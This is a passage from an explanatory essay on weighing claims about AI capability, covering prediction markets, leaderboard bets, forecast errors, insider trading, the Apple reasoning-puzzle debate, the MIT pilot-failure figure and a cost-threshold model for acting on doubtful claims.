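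Both prices came from very little trading. When the price was 82 cents, the market had 99 traders and a total volume of about $6,000, and some of the trades at that price were worth $10 or less. When the price was 15 cents, the total volume was only $10,014. In such a thin market, one person with a few hundred dollars and a strong opinion may move the price a long way, and others have little to gain from correcting it.

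The mathematical claims from autumn 2026 would be just as sensitive to wording. Take three invented questions about the Riemann hypothesis, all with a deadline of December 31, 2026:

- "Will the Lean and Mathlib communities certify an AI-assisted proof?" resolves to yes, because they did so in November.
- "Will the Clay Mathematics Institute award its prize for an AI-assisted proof?" resolves to no, because the institute's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication.
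- "Will an AI prove it without human help?" should resolve to no on Levent Alpöge's own account, since he says he steered Claude toward the approach that worked.

A forecasting question that copied the official Navier–Stokes prize problem could resolve to yes once experts accepted OpenAI's proof, but a question about fluids with no outside force would stay open. Resolving the second question to yes based on the headline "AI solves Navier–Stokes" would be wrong even if OpenAI's proof is correct.

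### Markets on the "best" model

In some of the most common AI markets, people bet on which company will have the best model at the end of a month. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* covers a 2025 market in which "best" meant the highest score on LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The resolver would check the leaderboard at noon on October 31 with "style control" off. Style control adjusts the ratings for features such as length and formatting, which can win votes without making an answer more accurate.

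Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* describes a market that used the same leaderboard with style control on. Two markets could therefore resolve to different "best" companies on the same day, both correctly under their own rules. A tie would go to the company whose name came first alphabetically, so Anthropic would beat Google, OpenAI and xAI.

Traders in these markets make money by predicting what the voters will like and when companies will release their models, not by finding out which model is more capable. A trader who had learned in April 2025 that Meta was entering a version of Llama 4 made to please voters would have had good reason to bet on a higher rating for Meta, but no reason to expect better work from the model people could download.

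A price change in a leaderboard market can still be informative about the leaderboard itself. If a company's price rises from 20% to 60% after a new model appears on the site, traders now think the company will probably finish first. An analyst who wants to know about coding or science ability needs a question that a coding or science test will settle.

### How accurate have the forecasts been?

Several well-known forecasts predicted AI milestones too late, including those for the math Olympiad and the informatics Olympiad. *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022) asked Metaculus users about informatics, and 41 made forecasts. The community predicted November 28, 2025, but the question resolved to February 3 of that year, almost ten months earlier.

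Expert panels have made similar errors. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and practiced forecasters about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a benchmark of difficult competitive programming problems. The panel's median forecast for 2026 was a score of 14%, but GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one problem set. Problem sets can differ in difficulty, so this score alone doesn't show exactly how far off the panel was.

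These cases don't prove that forecasters always underestimate AI, because people remember the forecasts that AI beat. Metaculus' date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026, though it had moved earlier over a longer period. Sarma and colleagues note that such forecasts, which depend on capability thresholds, went from about 50 years away to about five. Recent forecasters seem to have decided that part of this shift went too far, or that the remaining conditions would take longer to meet.

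A change in a forecast date doesn't measure capability, and small differences in wording can move the date more than years of progress do. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. Even for a single definition, how the question was asked could shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

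A run of surprises can also be weaker evidence against a panel than it looks. Suppose a panel gives ten events a 20% chance each, and six of them happen. If the events were independent and the forecasts were right, six or more would happen only about 0.6% of the time, so this result would be strong evidence that the panel was too cautious. But if one new training method made all six happen, they would count as closer to one surprise than six. Questions about mathematics, coding and science olympiads in the same year are likely to be linked in this way.

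A single forecast can still help if the forecaster says beforehand how the result would change their beliefs. Christiano wrote in 2022 that an Olympiad gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which doubles the odds. He said he would change his mind less if AI won gold in only some years without solving the hardest problems. That is roughly what happened, so by his own standard the result justified a smaller change than the gold-medal headlines suggested.

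### Insiders and disputed votes

OpenAI fired an employee who had used its confidential information to trade on prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Fidji Simo, the company's head of applications, told staff about the dismissal in early 2026. OpenAI didn't disclose the person's name or trades. Knibbs notes in *OpenAI fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets like Polymarket* that Wired also reported that the data service Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspected insider trades around OpenAI events.

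Some of the trading patterns are hard to explain as luck. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that 13 newly created accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. This doesn't prove that the traders had inside information, and a browser launch doesn't test what a model can do.

Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that prediction markets have encouraged people with inside information to trade, on the argument that their bets add a useful "signal". A well-informed bet can make a price more accurate, but an employee who bets that a model will reach some score may know only that the company is about to announce it. If the market resolves on the company's word, the employee wins whether or not the score holds up. A price jump caused by such a bet is therefore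 not independent evidence for the announced score.

Traders can also predict an event correctly and still lose their bets because of how the market's question is resolved. By late 2025, traders had bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket would launch its American platform that year. The company then opened it to a small group of testers, and Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that traders disagreed about whether this counted as "live". The question went to a vote of token holders. AI companies often release models to selected customers first, so a market on whether a model will be "released" by some date can easily run into the same dispute.

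CryptoSlate describes a worse case, in which a $16 million market on whether the Trump administration would declassify UFO files in 2025 resolved to yes even though no documents had been released. Neither market concerned AI, but Polymarket's AI questions can be decided by the same kind of vote. Before relying on a disputed verdict, an analyst should therefore look for the evidence the voters had, such as a published proof or an outside test, because without it the vote shows only which side had more tokens.

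## When is disbelief the mistake?

Some forecasters underestimated AI by expecting it to win Olympiad gold years later than it did. Analysts can also underestimate AI by accepting a weak argument that it can't do something. Two negative claims spread especially widely in 2025: that reasoning models don't really reason, and that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail. Both began with real findings, but the popular versions go well beyond them.

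### Apple's puzzles

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested them on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks need at least 31 moves and 10 disks need at least 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there.

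Shojaee and colleagues ran each model 25 times on each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks, but every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. Near that size, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution method didn't help. The researchers suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

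The best-known reply to Apple's paper, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), began as a joke, and Claude Opus wrote most of it, according to Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*. But it raised the serious objection that the models had scored zero on River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, which have no solution if the boat holds only three people, as Apple's did.

Lawsen also blamed the Hanoi failures on output limits. At 10 tokens per move, a model that can write 64,000 tokens can fit the 12-disk solution (about 41,000 tokens) but not the 13-disk one (about 82,000). Most models failed before 9 disks, however, so Lawsen suggested they had cut their answers short before reaching the limit. When he asked several models for a program that prints the 15-disk solution, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

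In response, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and the largest Hanoi ones. They noted that with 8 disks, the first wrong move came around move 40 of 255, long before any output limit. They also rejected programs as answers because the models had probably seen the standard code in training. RCR Wireless (2025) likewise dismissed such answers as "sophisticated library search".

A replication with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro supported one side on Tower of Hanoi and the other on River Crossing. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, which made output limits much less important. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks. But it solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves. It also had little trouble with three pairs, where most of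 the models Apple tested had already failed, so not all reasoning models share that failure.

Long puzzles can defeat a model that makes only small errors. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that slight errors in how a model weighs earlier tokens build up over a long task, until the total crosses a threshold and the model produces a wrong token. In their formula, accuracy depends on the task's length c, a noise rate r, and the number q of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. With q = 2, it simplifies to:

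accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The table uses an invented noise rate of 0.0001. For comparison, it shows a model that gets each move wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others.

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy with independent 1% errors | Accuracy from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 14% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 1% |

The last column starts near 100% and then drops steeply, much like Apple's results, even though the model works the same way at every size. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on three models and eight tasks, with about 200,000 prompts. It usually fit well but failed completely in one case. (Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which made two of the three models.)

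Counting disks also makes progress look small. If a model has an independent 1% chance of error on each move, it has an even chance of completing about 69 moves without a mistake, enough for 6 disks. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% extends this to about 693 moves, but that is enough for only 9 disks.

A different harness can remove the limit. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that completed a Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves. The system asked for one move at a time and repeated each request until one answer was k votes ahead. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). If p is 99%, a three-vote lead would solve a 20-disk puzzle about 34% of the time, and a four-vote lead about 99% of the time. The researchers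 had divided the task into single moves beforehand, so this tested execution rather than planning.

Apple's results therefore support the narrower claim that the reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't reliably write out hundreds of dependent moves by themselves. That mattered to anyone planning to leave a model alone with a long job, but it was a poor basis for predicting what models could do with a program to catch their errors. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis later ran to 17 million lines, but Lean could reject any step that didn't follow.

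### The 95% of pilots that "fail"

In August 2025, Estrada reported in Fortune that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing (*MIT report*, 2025). The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab. According to PPC Land, the researchers examined more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences.

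The report's own wording is narrower. As quoted in Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025), 5% of integrated pilots are "extracting millions in value", while most have "no measurable P&L impact", meaning no measurable effect on the company's profit and loss. A pilot that saves ten employees an hour a week may be useful without visibly changing a large company's profits, and a new pilot may not have had time to affect them.

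It's also unclear what the 95% is a percentage of. According to the summary in Rossman Partners' *State of AI Report by MIT*, 60% of organizations had evaluated an AI system built for businesses, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had one in production. By that count, a quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot reached production. If the 95% comes from these figures, most of the "failures" are organizations that never ran a pilot. By comparison, over 80% of organizations had piloted general chatbots, and about 40% had deployed them.

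If the 5% comes from the interviews instead, it represents about three organizations. Even in a random sample of 52, three successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 16%, and people who attend industry conferences or agree to interviews aren't a random sample.

The same report found that employees at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, according to Fortune (2025), while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. A company could therefore see no return on its official projects while its staff used AI every day. Frequent use doesn't prove that the staff saved time, since the programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

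Kanerika's *State of AI Report 2026* (2026), a software vendor's summary of McKinsey's 2026 survey, gives a later and less dramatic figure: AI contributed to operating profit at 37% of companies, unchanged from 2025. The two studies used different questions and different respondents, so the difference between 5% and 37% doesn't measure progress. Both suggest that many companies have had trouble turning AI into profit.

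A pilot that shows no measurable profit is weak evidence about what the models can do. Suppose this happens 80% of the time if the AI can do the work, and 99% of the time if it can't. An analyst who was 60% confident in the AI's ability should still be 55% confident after one such result.

### Bad reasons to dismiss a claim

A company's motive is a reason to give its announcement little weight, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. Suppose a developer would announce a true result with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.8. The announcement then raises a 20% belief in the result to only 22%, but the motive doesn't lower it below 20%. Motives are also easy to find on any side. VentureBeat reports that some people saw the debate over Apple's paper as corporate positioning, because Apple's own models trailed its rivals'. Apple's motives have no bearing on whether six pairs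 can cross the river, which is a mathematical question.

Another common mistake is to treat an old model's failure as a fact about AI in general. Someone who cites Apple's paper in December 2026 is citing tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Current models may fail too, but an analyst who claims this has to rerun the test on one or explain why better models would still fail. The rerun needs a suitable harness and a reliable connection, because technical problems can make outside testers' scores too low.

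Some skeptics set a test and then call it meaningless once a model passes. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI reasoning test and had been skeptical of AI, instead acknowledged that the progress was genuine when OpenAI's models scored 75.7%, above the human result of 64.2%, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype*. Proposing a harder test afterward, as ARC Prize has done, is fair if the skeptic first admits that the model passed the old one.

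Developers change their criteria too. Claude Opus 4.7 did much worse than its predecessor on MRCR, a test of how well a model handles long texts full of distractions. Anthropic said it had been phasing the test out because people don't use long texts that way. This may be a good reason, but it is less convincing because Anthropic gave it after the bad score.

### LeCun's reply after the Riemann proof

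Skeptics can also answer a narrow claim by pointing to an unrelated weakness. Yann LeCun was answering a very broad claim in November 2026, so his comments aren't an example of this, though they can look like one. Two days after Levent Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk didn't name a model or give specific evidence in his post.

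LeCun replied that "we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving", meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere and in all conditions. He said that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. Other users objected that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training and that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers (NDTV, 2026). Those taxis would refute a claim that AI can't drive, but they don't refute LeCun's claim, because a service that covers only certain areas isn't level 5.

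LeCun is right that success in mathematics doesn't necessarily carry over to driving or robotics. An AI can attempt a proof step thousands of times and have Lean check each attempt, but a self-driving car can't safely learn from repeated crashes. This difference has been known since 1988 as Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers can match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they can match a one-year-old at perception and movement.

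LeCun hadn't changed his criterion either. In April 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk*, he said that AI systems smarter than humans could learn to drive in less than a day. In the same interview, he listed reasoning, planning, persistent memory and an understanding of the physical world as essential features of human intelligence that AI lacked. The Riemann proof is evidence against his claim about reasoning, but it is almost no evidence about whether AI understands the physical world.

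His reply states a fact about cars, so it also gives no reason to doubt the mathematical proof. He didn't present it as one, but someone who reposts it to cast doubt on the proof is treating it as one.

Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, made a more specific claim than Musk did. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports his view that the proof shows AI has exceeded the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major field, and that models will be able to automate all of AI research. Open-ended research is a better test of this than driving, because Wang was writing mainly about intellectual work. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two research questions but chose their experiments badly, which a proof checker could not have detected. Newer models may do better, but showing this would require a new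 test, because it can't be inferred from the Riemann hypothesis proof.

### The best case for skepticism

The most persuasive skeptics accept the reported results and question what people conclude from them. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Enthusiasts repeated these numbers without mentioning that the test used a simplified Firefox that lacked important defenses. Nearly all the full successes also relied on the same two bugs, which have since been fixed. When Anthropic removed those bugs, the success rate fell to 4.4%.

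Anyone who took the 72% as the chance of breaking into an ordinary Firefox browser was badly misled. The comparison still shows a large gain if Opus 4.6 had the same two bugs available but could rarely exploit them.

Skeptics add that people often infer a general ability from a benchmark, and then economic upheaval from that ability, with little evidence for either step. They also complain that enthusiasts overlook negative results, such as studies in which models learned shortcuts that worked on one version of a task but not on others. These are good objections to broad forecasts, but they matter much less for a specific result that outsiders have checked.

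Critics of the skeptics say that skeptics examine optimistic claims line by line but accept pessimistic ones with far less scrutiny. Prominent researchers have confidently announced fundamental limits of language models for years, and their record has been poor. The critics also ask what evidence would change a skeptic's mind. Someone who says that a model lacks "genuine intelligence" should be able to answer that, because otherwise the claim is as hard to test as Noam Brown's line about top human intelligence.

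### Acting on a claim you doubt

An analyst can think a claim is probably false and still have good reason to act on it. Let p be the probability that the claim is true. Acting on a false claim costs F, the cost of a false alarm. Failing to act on a true one costs M, the cost of a miss. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of waiting is p × M. Acting is cheaper when:

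(1 − p) × F < p × M

Adding p × F to both sides gives F < p × (F + M), so the analyst should act when:

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

Suppose a developer claims that its new model can break into a widely used type of server, and a security team and an investor both give the claim a 30% chance of being true. The security team can spend $100,000 on emergency protection, which would prevent a $1 million loss if the claim is true. In that case, waiting would cost the team $900,000 more than acting. The investor can buy the developer's shares, and would gain $50,000 if the claim is true or lose $100,000 if it is false.

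| | Security team | Investor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of a miss | $900,000 | $50,000 |
| Threshold for acting | 10% | 67% |
| Expected cost of acting at 30% | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Expected cost of waiting at 30% | $270,000 | $15,000 |
| Cheaper choice | Act | Wait |

The team and the investor agree about the evidence, so neither has to persuade the other. The team's decision to act is no reason to tell its managers that the claim is true, and the investor's decision to wait doesn't mean the claim is hype.

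M should be the loss that acting would prevent, minus the cost of acting. If the emergency protection stopped only half of the damage, it would prevent a $500,000 loss for $100,000, so the cost of a miss would fall to $400,000 and the team's threshold would rise to 20%. A team that acts on claims with a 10% chance of being true should also expect nine false alarms for every true claim. If colleagues start to ignore its warnings as a result, each false alarm costs more than $100,000, and the threshold should rise.

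The team and the investor could also pay for better evidence before deciding. A quick test that always gave the right answer would be worth up to $70,000 to the team, because it would avoid the expected cost of acting on a false claim. It would be worth up to $15,000 to the investor, who would otherwise wait at that expected cost. A slow test is worth less to the team, because attackers may get the model before the result arrives.
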